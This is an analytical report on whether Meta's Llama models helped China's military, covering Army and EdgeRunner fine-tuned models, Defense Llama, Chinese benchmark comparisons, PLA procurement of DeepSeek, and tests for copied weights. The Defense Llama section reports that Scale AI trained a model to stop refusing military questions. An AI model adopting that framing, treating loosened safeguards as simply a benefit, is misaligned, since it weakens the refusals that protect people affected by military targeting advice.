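The closest thing to a commercial Llama-related product came from DataExa, a Xiamen company whose reported clients include PLA theatre commands. In November 2023 it publicised a "Tianji military large model", which it says serves more than 70 military scenarios, from combat command to coordinating drone swarms. DataExa developed Tianji on a platform that offered Llama, ChatGLM (a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI) and BLOOM (an open model from an international research project). Recorded Future advises scepticism towards vendors' claims. In a video DataExa released of the Tianji interface in use, the intelligence chatbot was running on ChatGLM.

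## Can a fine-tuned open model be of real use to a military?

ChatBIT's published results show little more than a chatbot for basic military questions, but others have used the same method and documented it better. The US Army's attempt followed a large experiment in 2022, in which analysts at its Research and Analysis Center used a small open model called T0 to summarise documents on classified networks. T0 often did well but struggled with text full of Army jargon and descriptions of Army equipment. The center then fine-tuned three generations of a model called TRACLM to fix this, as Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*.

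### What the Army's fine-tuning achieved

The training material came from more than 4,300 unclassified Army manuals, regulations and orders, totaling about 80 million tokens, which the center downloaded from a public website. The team built the first version on RedPajama with 3 billion parameters, the second on Llama 2 with 7 billion, and the third on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. For the third version, the team used a larger open model to turn the Army text into about 500,000 questions and answers, then mixed in about 300,000 general ones. The final training run took 26 hours on four data-centre chips.

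To test the results, the center built a set of multiple-choice tests called MilBench. It has 577 exam questions from Army officer courses and four sets of 10,000 language exercises based on military text, such as deciding whether one sentence correctly follows another. The team also ran MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Some of the scores, in percent correct:

| Model | Army exam questions | Next-sentence exercise | General knowledge |
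|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 (RedPajama 3B) | 31.5 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| TRACLM-v2 (Llama 2 7B) | 57.7 | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| TRACLM-v3 (Mistral 7B) | 69.9 | 85.6 | 61.3 |
| Mistral's own chat version of Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 75.1 | 52.0 |
| Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B | 72.9 | 59.5 | 66.6 |

The rise from 31% to 70% on the exam questions may not be due to fine-tuning alone, because the base model also changed at each step. The first version could not reliably follow instructions and scored about as well as guessing on general knowledge. Ruiz and Sell report no scores for the base models before fine-tuning. The closest comparison is Mistral's own chat version of TRACLM-v3's base model, which scored 9 points lower than TRACLM-v3 on both the exam questions and general knowledge. Much of TRACLM-v3's lead may therefore have come from better general training and not from the Army manuals.

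Llama 3 8B, which nobody had adapted for the Army, did slightly better than TRACLM-v3 on the exam. The gap was only about 17 questions and could be chance, and TRACLM-v3 stayed ahead on three of the four language exercises. Still, on the exam the Army could have gained as much by waiting for a better base model as it did by fine-tuning an older one. That gives some support to people who worry about open releases, since most of the improvement would come from each newly released model. It also supports those who think a military dataset adds little.

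Ruiz and Sell's sample conversations are better evidence for fine-tuning than the scores are. They asked TRACLM-v3 and Zephyr, a general chatbot made from the same Mistral model, about supplying an armoured brigade with "Class III" and "Class V" items. TRACLM correctly interpreted these as fuel and ammunition, while Zephyr interpreted them as consumables and repair parts, an error that would make it useless to a logistics officer. TRACLM also listed the Army's eight principles of sustainment. Ruiz and Sell credit it with perfect recall, but it gave "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". Two specialists missed this error in an example they chose to publish, so a tired staff officer would probably miss one like it too.

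The study has no comparison with a closed model because Ruiz and Sell wanted to keep their test questions secret. A commercial service might log the questions, and a model trained on them would get a meaninglessly high score. Ruiz and Sell also report that TRACLM-v3 could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, hallucinated more as it neared that limit, and sometimes produced answers naming OpenAI as its creator. They urged extreme caution before anyone built it into Army systems. These findings are now dated, since the open models of 2026 are far more capable than those available to the center.

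### A laptop model against GPT-5

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison, testing a fine-tuned open-weight model against GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on four sets of military questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. A third language model graded the written answers against reference answers. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, so they had an interest in the outcome.

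Both models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. At the medium setting, which the company recommends, the results were:

| Test | Questions | How the questions were made | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | With AI help, checked by officers | 27% fewer | Tie |
| Combat medic | 446 | With AI help, checked by officers | 32% more | Tie |
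| Cyber operations | 142 | By a former Army expert, without AI | 39% more | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI help, checked by officers | 5% fewer | Win |

Over all three settings, EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The company overstates this result by calling it parity with GPT-5, because a tie means only that the test could not detect a difference between the two models. On cyber operations, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 and still tied, because 142 questions are too few to show whether a gap of that size is real.

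The company also withheld the absolute scores, so readers cannot directly see how large a "5% fewer errors" win is, but the published margins of error give an upper bound. If a model gets a share e of n questions wrong, the standard error of that share, as a fraction of e, is √((1 − e)/(e × n)). For GPT-5 on the 5,000 questions, the reported value of 1.73% implies that e is about 40%. The grader could also award half marks, in which case e would be lower. EdgeRunner's win is therefore at most about two percentage points.

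The design of the tests favoured EdgeRunner in other ways too. The company made the AI-assisted questions with a modified version of the system that produced its training data, although it removed close duplicates. All three wins came on those questions, and none came on the cyber set, which a person wrote from scratch. The models also had to answer from memory. In practice a user can attach the relevant manual, as EdgeRunner's own software allows, and a general model then needs military fine-tuning much less. The company published no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much the 1.6 million records helped.

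Even with all these caveats, the result is impressive for a model of this size. The model came fairly close to a leading closed model on doctrine questions, and it can run on a good laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 95 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, which is still faster than most people read. GPT-5 ran at about 155 tokens a second over the internet.

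Training the final model took some skill, and a careless team can easily make a good base model worse. The company made more than 40 full training runs. In one series, a tenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, raised errors on the general military test from 13% above the final model's level to 128% above it.

EdgeRunner AI has since built another model, EdgeRunner-Camo, with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that the model cut error rates on six new Army benchmarks by up to 37%, presumably the result on the best of the six. The training environment was cleared for sensitive unclassified data, so this project could draw on more than the public manuals the Army center had used.

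### Defense Llama

The best-known American counterpart to ChatBIT is Defense Llama. The contractor Scale AI announced it three days after the Reuters story, on the day Meta opened Llama to US defence work. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy to help users plan operations and study adversaries' weaknesses. The model is available only in controlled government environments.

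DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) gives another reason for the fine-tuning. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal work, said that ordinary models kept refusing military questions, even on classified networks with approved users. He said an officer who asks for a plan during an exercise and is told to seek a diplomatic solution will "slam the laptop closed". Scale AI trained the model to stop refusing such questions and to write in the style of the intelligence agencies. In a demonstration, a commercial model declined to discuss Iran's tactics against coalition forces, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs about them, though the answer was hardly secret knowledge. The fine-tuning mostly reduced refusals rather than adding expertise, which is still a real benefit to an army.

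A Scale AI advertisement raised doubts about the model's expertise. It showed the model recommending guided bombs for destroying a concrete building with little collateral damage. Munitions specialists told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, said that it misidentified a warhead and that no recommendation could be worth much without more information about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones worried that a non-specialist would be less likely to question the false details. Scale AI replied that the image was not meant to represent what the deployed model produces, and added a caption saying it was for demonstration only. That is a fair defence of the model, but it means the public has no authentic example of the model's work on this kind of task.

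Little is known about how Defense Llama is used. Tadross said that some users in combatant commands already had access on certain networks, but would not name the units or the networks. Scale AI did not tell The Intercept whether customers used the model in the way the advertisement showed. Scale AI's later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, mentions tests against the company's own defence benchmarks but gives no scores. Defense Llama got further than ChatBIT is known to have got, because some military users had it on real networks, but it is weaker evidence of performance than the Army study.

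### What an army gains by holding the weights

The ability to run a model on a classified network was decisive for the Army's analysts in 2022, who had no commercial alternative there. It matters less to the United States now. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and DW's list of them includes makers of closed models such as OpenAI and Google. The PLA cannot expect an American company to install a closed model on its networks, so among American models, open weights help China much more than they help the United States.

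The ability to run a model without a connection is harder to replace. FitzGerald and colleagues note that in wartime an enemy can destroy the data centre or the network that links it to the user. A ship keeping radio silence or a brigade under jamming can also be cut off. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reports that American officials were already looking for models that could run on local computers and draw on narrower sets of data. An army could get such a model without published weights by buying a copy from a closed developer, but few developers would want their most valuable asset on thousands of laptops that an enemy might capture.

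A third benefit of an open model to an army is control, and the Pentagon learned its value in 2026. Its classified systems depended on Anthropic, which insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply chain risk and began to replace its models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the work had moved by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake. He had told Breaking Defense (2026) in May that open-source suppliers were a new part of the effort to diversify.

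Downloaded weights remove some of this dependence, because an army can test a version and then keep it unchanged for years. But that version becomes outdated. Michael also complained that the leading model changes every month, and TRACLM-v3 did no better on the Army exam than a general model released within months of its own base model.

With open weights, an army can also fine-tune a model on its own secrets without the data leaving a military network. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through their service, but the customer's records then pass through the developer's systems. The army's fine-tuned model has to stay on the military network too, since it may repeat what it learned to anyone who can query it. Ruiz and Sell raise a subtler worry, "classification by compilation", in which a model trained only on unclassified text combines harmless facts into something that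 ought to be secret.

Cost matters less, because a large military could afford either a hosted model or a local one. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a hosted model costs about $249 a year for a user who asks it 25 questions a day, but $6,273 if each request sets off a chain of research steps. They treat local use as free once the army has bought the hardware, which ignores electricity and technicians.

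### What the download leaves out

An army that adopts an open model still has to supply the data and the experts. American developers could start with thousands of public manuals, but these cover only an army's language and procedures. To predict equipment failures or recognise an opponent's habits, a model needs maintenance logs, sensor records and reports from exercises, which the army must have collected and kept in usable order. The army also needs people who can tell whether the model's answers are right. EdgeRunner AI used three officers with more than 45 years of combined experience just to check the questions in its test.

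Integration is probably the largest gap. One US official told Vincent that a commercial model at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The government's portal, GenAI.mil, offered leading models, but the official could not build agents with it or connect it to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's impression, and the twelvefold difference should not be taken literally, but it suggests that a good model can lose most of its benefit when it is cut off from the user's files and software. The problem is bigger on the battlefield. The Army's new command platform joins more than 40 applications, and Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes it as a potentially attractive target for hackers.

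Small teams can sometimes do this work cheaply. Sherwood's *How a grassroots Air Force team built the future of AI* describes how airmen with some laptops and no budget built an AI framework that works offline. The Air Force's own public affairs office published the story, so its claim that the framework already influences operations warrants some caution. But a motivated PLA unit could presumably do something similar.

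Users need training as well. The Pentagon has sent instructors to teach sailors how to build AI agents, and another official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Staff will learn to use the tools this way, but they may not learn when to distrust the output. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety specialist at the AI Now Institute, argues there is little reason to expect people who check an AI's work to catch every mistake. The error in TRACLM's list of principles is a small example.

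### Which tasks benefit

The most plausible gains are in paperwork. The contractor Lockheed Martin put Llama into a tool that more than 40,000 of its employees were using to process large amounts of text on the company's own premises. Fortune reported that Oracle adapted Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. In both cases, the model saves reading time, and the user can check the answer against the source. The same is true of translation, summaries, routine code and questions about regulations. Doing these jobs well would save an army many staff hours, and a current open model is good enough for most of them with little or no fine-tuning.

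The benefit for planning is less certain. A model can quickly draft several plans, which might help a staff that would otherwise have time for only one. The U.S. Army took a planning tool called COA-GPT to its largest experiment in July 2026. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the tool lets leaders generate and compare options, but gives no measure of whether the chosen plans were better. For selecting weapons or targets, a fine-tuned chatbot could easily do more harm than good, because a wrong detail is hard to spot and can kill people. Specialised software and trained teams already do that work.

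None of the published work on TRACLM, EdgeRunner or Defense Llama measures a military outcome. The studies count correct answers, and the companies and the Pentagon count users. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports a very large count, but some of those people may have tried the tool only once or used it for trivial tasks. An exercise run with and without the model would be better evidence, especially if the judges did not know which staffs had used it and a third group had the same base model without fine-tuning. Until someone publishes such a trial, the case for a real but modest benefit in office work rests mainly on what the models can visibly do, and the case for an advantage in combat is mostly conjecture.

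## Did the PLA have Chinese models that were as good?

If language models mostly reduce an army's office work, Llama gave the PLA an advantage only where it saved more work than the next-best model would have. The obvious alternatives are the models that Chinese companies and universities published. Several were good, but most came out after Llama, so the comparison depends on when a PLA-linked team picked its base model.

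### What a Chinese team could download, and when

Exam scores are the easiest way to compare the models. MMLU, which the US Army's analysts also ran, tests general knowledge in English, and C-Eval is a similar test in Chinese. Both offer four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

In September 2023 two Chinese developers published scores for their own models and Meta's side by side. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, did so for the start-up Baichuan, and Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, for Alibaba. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, later gave dated scores for the models of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Where the reports disagree, the table shows both figures:

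| Model | Weights available | C-Eval (Chinese) | MMLU (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023, leaked in March | 28.5–31.8 | 46.3–47.7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 23.7 | 25.2 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | June 2023 | 51.7 | 45.2–47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 35.8–41.4 | 55.0–55.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| Baichuan 1 13B | By September 2023 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | September 2023 | 58.1–59.0 | 59.2–59.5 |
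| Qwen 14B | September 2023 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | October 2023 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Yi-34B | By December 2023 | Too late for these reports | Too late for these reports |

A team choosing in the spring of 2023 had a good reason to prefer LLaMA. ChatGLM-6B scored no better than guessing in either language, while LLaMA-13B answered nearly half of the English questions correctly. ChatGLM-6B was probably better than its scores suggest. It got exactly zero on a programming test and a set of reasoning tasks, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required format than a complete lack of ability.

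LLaMA was not much better than guessing on Chinese questions either. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, LLaMA-13B's scores correspond to knowing 5–9% of the answers on C-Eval and 28–30% on MMLU. Yang and colleagues explain that two-thirds of LLaMA's training data came from a web crawl that Meta had filtered to keep only English.

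China also had a large open model before LLaMA existed. Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B in August 2022, and Zeng and colleagues cite an outside evaluation that rated it as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, which Meta said LLaMA-13B could beat. But GLM-130B has ten times as many parameters as LLaMA-13B, so its weights take up about 260 gigabytes in the usual format, compared with 26. The PLA could certainly afford the hardware to run it, but a university group like the one behind ChatBIT might not have had that hardware.

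LLaMA's advantage at this size lasted about four months. In late June 2023 Zhipu and Tsinghua released ChatGLM2-6B, which roughly matched LLaMA-13B in English with half as many parameters and scored far higher in Chinese. By September Baichuan and Alibaba had models that beat Llama 2 13B in both languages.

The Chinese developers had an interest in making their own models look good. But Bai and colleagues at Alibaba, who had no reason to favor Baichuan, gave Baichuan 2 nearly the same scores as its developers had. They gave Llama 2 13B almost six points more on C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam, than Baichuan's developers had, which shows how much a score can depend on how the test is run. Even with that higher score, Llama 2 13B was nearly 18 points behind Baichuan 2 on the exam.

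Meta kept its lead a little longer among larger models. None of the Chinese models in the September reports matched Llama 2 70B in English. The gap seems to have closed around the end of 2023. *YAYI 2* (2023), a December report on another Chinese model, compares that model with 01.AI's Yi-34B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. According to *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's own account, Yi-34B generally scored about as well as GPT-3.5. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 got 68.5 on MMLU, about the same as Llama 2 70B. The NORINCO researchers who proposed Llama 2 70B for training exercises in August 2024 could therefore have used a Chinese model of similar quality that had been available for at least eight months.

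By the summer of 2024, when the ChatBIT paper appeared, the newest small Chinese models were about as good as Meta's. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives MMLU scores of 68.4 for Llama 3 8B, 70.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and 72.4 for Zhipu's GLM-4-9B. Alibaba acknowledged that its largest model still trailed Llama 3 70B slightly in English, especially in comprehension and coding.

### What the exams reveal about military work

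A model can score well on C-Eval without being generally capable. Alibaba's smallest Qwen, with only 1.8 billion parameters, scored 54.7 on C-Eval and beat Llama 2 70B. But it solved only 21% of a set of school maths problems, while Llama 2 70B solved 63%, so it would be a poor choice for comparing military courses of action. The Qwen model had probably been trained on much more Chinese text than Llama, perhaps including exam questions like those in the test. Bai and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question, which catches copies but not close paraphrases.

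General exams seem to predict how well a model will answer questions about military doctrine. In the US Army's tests of five models, the ranking on MMLU was identical to the ranking on the officer exams. The ranking was different when the models had to judge whether one sentence correctly follows another, and Llama 3 8B came fourth despite having the best general knowledge. ChatBIT answered questions about military knowledge, presumably in Chinese, so a base model with better Chinese scores would probably have made a better ChatBIT. General exams are a much weaker guide to how well a model would work in AVIC's jammer or NUDT's satellite planner, which had to turn technical inputs into usable commands.

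Chinese models also had practical advantages that the scores do not measure. Few of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary are Chinese, and Yang and colleagues found that it needed about twice as many tokens as Baichuan 2 to encode the same text. As a result, Llama 2 processes Chinese documents more slowly and can read less of them at once. ChatGLM2 could read 32,000 tokens at a time, sixteen times as many as its predecessor, which would be very useful to an analyst with long reports.

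Fine-tuning could have made up for some of Llama's weakness in Chinese, but probably not all of it. Yang and colleagues also tested Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, a version of LLaMA that Chinese developers had trained further on Chinese text. It scored 10 points higher than LLaMA-13B on C-Eval, less than half the gap to Baichuan's first 13B model. Its score on school maths fell from 21% to 12%, and its English got slightly worse. A military dataset might have had different effects, but a team that started with LLaMA had to spend some effort teaching the model Chinese.

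### Institutions that used both

Patents show that Chinese military researchers saw serious alternatives to Llama. In October 2024 NORINCO's ordnance academy applied for a patent on an intelligence system much more ambitious than ChatBIT. As Recorded Future describes it, the inventors start with a military language model based on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. They fine-tune it on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery, technical intelligence and open sources. They divide this material into nine datasets, from which they build two more. One holds the latest intelligence, which the system draws on when it queries the model. The other contains fine-tuning examples, which military specialists check and supplement.

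The inventors say the model can support every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results. The patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but it did not have to test whether the system works, and Recorded Future did not assess the technical claims either. Still, NORINCO's researchers would hardly have based their most sensitive design on a Chinese model if they had thought only Llama was good enough for serious intelligence work. Others in the same conglomerate had proposed Llama 2 for training exercises two months earlier.

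The AMS centre where ChatBIT's Geng Guotong worked seems to have considered the models roughly interchangeable. Its patent application for a news-brief tool mentions BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model as well as Llama. The tool's task is close to ChatBIT's, and the application came only six months after the ChatBIT paper. The contractor DataExa offered Llama on its platform in 2023, but in September 2024 it applied for a patent on fine-tuning a military model with Qwen as the base.

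None of these documents reports a trial of Llama against a Chinese model on the same military task. They show that by the second half of 2024 PLA-linked developers were willing to design systems around either, but they do not show which models were good enough in the spring of 2023, when ChatGLM was much weaker.

### Why choose Llama, then?

People who think Llama gave the PLA something extra have a good reply, which is that Chinese military researchers would have had little reason to pick a foreign model that was weak in Chinese and whose licence forbade their work if Chinese models were equal. Engineers who use a model every day may know about strengths that exams don't measure, so the researchers' choice is some evidence that Llama was better.

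The choice of Llama would be stronger evidence if the researchers had explained it. In the ChatBIT abstract, Zhang and colleagues give no reason for using LLaMA. Cheung writes that Chinese researchers saw potential in Llama's flexibility and efficiency, but cites an article about what Llama 3.1 meant for China's AI content industry. That article appeared in the magazine *China Outsourcing* in 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, so it cannot show why the ChatBIT team had chosen a much older model.

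Timing best explains why ChatBIT was built on LLaMA. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list "ChatBIT" as a keyword in *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding*, and two of them later worked on the military paper, so the name was in use by 2023. The team also used the first LLaMA rather than Llama 2, which suggests they started before Llama 2 came out in July of that year. If they began that spring, LLaMA was a reasonable pick, because the small Chinese alternative was poor and the large one needed a lot of hardware. This evidence is circumstantial, since the earlier ChatBIT could have been a general chatbot built on another model.

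Timing explains the later projects much less well. Meta released Llama 2 a few weeks after ChatGLM2 came out, and the NUDT inventors were still using the 7-billion-parameter version in October 2024. By then Qwen 7B had been available for over a year. It was clearly better than Llama 2 7B on the scores Bai and colleagues had reported, with 63.5 against 32.5 on C-Eval and 58.2 against 46.8 on MMLU.

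They may have done so because other people had already published instructions for adapting Llama. A Chinese review, *类ChatGPT大模型发展、应用和前景*, describes a series of public models based on LLaMA, including Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Baize. The ChatBIT team knew about Vicuna, since they used it as their comparison. KnowLM, a Chinese project that built models on Llama, published more than 280,000 Chinese training examples for extracting information from text, which is much of what an open-source intelligence team wants to do. A small group could copy most of this work and add its own data. It is conjecture, though, that any PLA-linked team made its choice for this reason.

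Software may have mattered for similar reasons. Yang and colleagues report that most open models kept track of word order with the same method as Llama. They add that the fastest software of the time worked better with this method than with the one in their own 13-billion-parameter model, the Baichuan model closest in size to ChatBIT's base. Llama also had the better reputation. Bai and colleagues called it "widely regarded as the top open-source LLM" in the report in which Qwen outscored it.

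An engineer who chooses the most familiar model might save a few days or weeks. This technically counts as counterfactual uplift, but it is small and would shrink as people developed tools and recipes for Chinese models.

English-language sources are a less convincing reason for PLA researchers to have wanted Llama. Chinese analysts do read a lot of English, and one of ChatBIT's sample questions was about an American laboratory. But on MMLU, an English-language benchmark, LLaMA-13B was no better than ChatGLM2 and worse than Baichuan's first 13B model. The AMS centre's tool for news briefs works from English-language websites, yet its inventors were willing to consider Chinese models. English could have been a good reason to use Llama 2 70B in the second half of 2023, when it was ahead of its Chinese rivals.

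So Chinese researchers had several plausible reasons to choose Llama even if it was no better at the military task. Counting PLA-linked projects by base model and starting date would help show which reasons mattered. Llama's share should drop sharply among projects that began after mid-2023 if timing was the main reason, and decline slowly if habit and tools mattered more.

### What the PLA sought to buy

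Procurement notices are better evidence than research papers of what the PLA itself wanted. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation that included PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the records went back to at least October 2024, when a notice called for GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu to run on a military office network where the buyer could adapt them. That same month, the NUDT inventors, who worked in a different part of the PLA, filed their application based on Llama 2.

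DeepSeek then quickly became the favourite. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. Recorded Future found the first procurement document that mentioned DeepSeek in February 2025, and by late May it had counted more than 150 references in PLA and defence-industry records. That total includes repeated references to the same documents but was still well above the totals for ChatGLM and Qwen.

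Later in 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The totals differ because the three organisations searched different records and counted differently, but DeepSeek appeared far more often than other models in every comparison they made. The numbers are tiny for a platform that carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to Jamestown, though many military purchases presumably never appear there.

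The buyers wanted the models for a wide range of uses. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Other requests were for systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles, produce propaganda and train cyber units. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to model infrared and electromagnetic signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version that DeepSeek made from a Llama model, so a request for Chinese models can still depend on Meta's work.

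Some of the institutions that had worked with Llama also came to favor DeepSeek. Jamestown listed AVIC's Chengdu institute, whose engineers had used Llama 2 to choose jamming tactics, among the institutions backing DeepSeek in 2025. NUDT researchers recommended DeepSeek for electronic warfare. They may not be the same people who worked with Llama, but the change took less than a year, which suggests that neither institution depended on Llama.

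PLA experts disagreed about how good DeepSeek was. One paper that Jamestown cites describes it as small enough for drones, at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought R1 was far too big for small unmanned platforms. They considered V3 more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts may have meant smaller versions. Other analysts worried that DeepSeek's openness could expose code, leak data or help an enemy manipulate the system. PLA evaluators with such doubts about DeepSeek would hardly have trusted a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B with tactical decisions.

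The more impressive claims for DeepSeek also need checking. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same task would take a team of human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for much planning. Reuters could not verify the claim.

The notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are the best available for the ChatBIT years, but their report covers AI for command, intelligence and targeting in general and does not compare Llama with Chinese language models. They say the PLA was using language models trained on American chips, which bears more on chip exports than on open weights. In April McFaul and Bresnick announced a study of the PLA's procurement of language models, with findings due in the coming months. It had apparently not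 appeared by early December, and the newest reports that CSET listed in October were on other subjects. Such a study could be very useful if it gave quarterly counts of requests for each model since early 2023.

### How much the later purchases prove

The turn to DeepSeek shows that Llama did not make the PLA dependent on Meta. Once a strong Chinese model was available, military buyers asked for it within weeks. By 2026 they had several to choose from. IANS reports that one PLA project wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models without an internet connection. That year, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative to the Chinese models at the price and performance customers wanted.

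But V3 and R1 did not exist in 2023, so demand for them cannot show that a Chinese model was good enough then. The sudden interest in DeepSeek may even mean that military buyers were disappointed by earlier Chinese models, although DeepSeek's fame in early 2025 could also explain it. The exam scores have limits, but they are better evidence about 2023 because they cover the models that researchers could download at the time.

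A preference for Chinese models in tenders also doesn't prove that they were better than Llama. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on Western technology, a goal it calls "algorithmic sovereignty", and Reuters links DeepSeek's popularity with the PLA to that goal. An officer who thought Llama was better might still have been unwilling to request it in an official document. The same pressure would make it harder to move a Llama-based prototype from the laboratory into service, so whatever the PLA gained from Llama probably came mostly at the research stage.

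LLaMA-13B therefore most likely gave the PLA a direct head start of about four months on small models, mainly in English. Llama 2 70B may have given a similar head start on larger models in the second half of 2023. The ChatBIT team published a year after ChatGLM2 came out, so it had plenty of time to fine-tune a different model on the same 100,000 records. Without LLaMA, the team could probably have produced a model at least as good by the same date.

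This estimate assumes that the Chinese models would have been just as good if Meta had never released Llama. Alibaba's engineers say they built Qwen on a modified version of LLaMA's design, so without Llama, Qwen might have come later or been weaker.

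## Did Llama help China build its own models?

Alibaba's use of LLaMA's design for Qwen suggests that Llama may have given the PLA some indirect uplift through China's own models. Establishing this requires evidence that a Chinese model came out sooner or worked better because of Llama. It also requires evidence that the help came from the published weights rather than from Meta's research papers, which Meta could have published without releasing the weights.

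### What Sarah Wynn-Williams told the Senate

The boldest claim of this kind came from Wynn-Williams (2025), a former Meta executive, who said in a written statement to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". She also said that Meta began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other technologies in 2015, with the explicit goal of helping China outcompete American companies. She saw a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military models built on Llama.

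Meta called the testimony false, according to the technology news site eWeek, but this general denial does not settle whether Llama helped DeepSeek.

Wynn-Williams offered little support for the claims about Llama. In the statement, "I have the documents" refers to separate allegations about censorship tools and user data. The internal Meta document it quotes, which promised to help "promote the China Dream", was a sales pitch for letting Facebook into the Chinese market. The statement cites nothing for the sentence about DeepSeek or for the straight line. Wynn-Williams worked at the company for nearly seven years from 2011, so left about five years before Meta announced LLaMA and could not have seen its effects from the inside. The 2015 briefings cannot have included Llama either, because researchers had not yet invented the type of network it uses.

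There may be more evidence than the statement contains, because Wynn-Williams had filed whistleblower complaints with two federal agencies and was under a gag order Meta had obtained. As it stands, the testimony is an assertion about DeepSeek by someone with no evident first-hand knowledge of it, though it could still be true. Llama could have helped Chinese developers through its weights, its architecture, the training methods Meta published, or the software built around it, and there is better evidence on each of these.

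### Copied weights

Chinese developers could benefit from Llama most directly by training its weights further and releasing the result under a new name. Some did this openly, as with Chinese-Alpaca. It would matter much more if Qwen, Yi or DeepSeek had started from Llama's weights.

Outsiders can check whether a model was built from Llama's weights, because training from scratch starts with random numbers that leave traces in the finished weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes an experiment with four small models, trained from two sets of random numbers on two datasets. The test matched only the models that started from the same numbers, regardless of dataset. Further training does not easily hide a copy. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests could still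 recognise one descendant of Llama 2 after its developers had trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The same tests found no relation between Llama 2 7B and models with an identical architecture that other teams had trained from scratch.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared several Chinese models with Llama. Two of the measures they report, AWM and HuReF, come out close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for unrelated models:

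| Pair | AWM | HuReF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's chat version of it | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (French) | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B and Yi-6B | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.008 | 0.38 |

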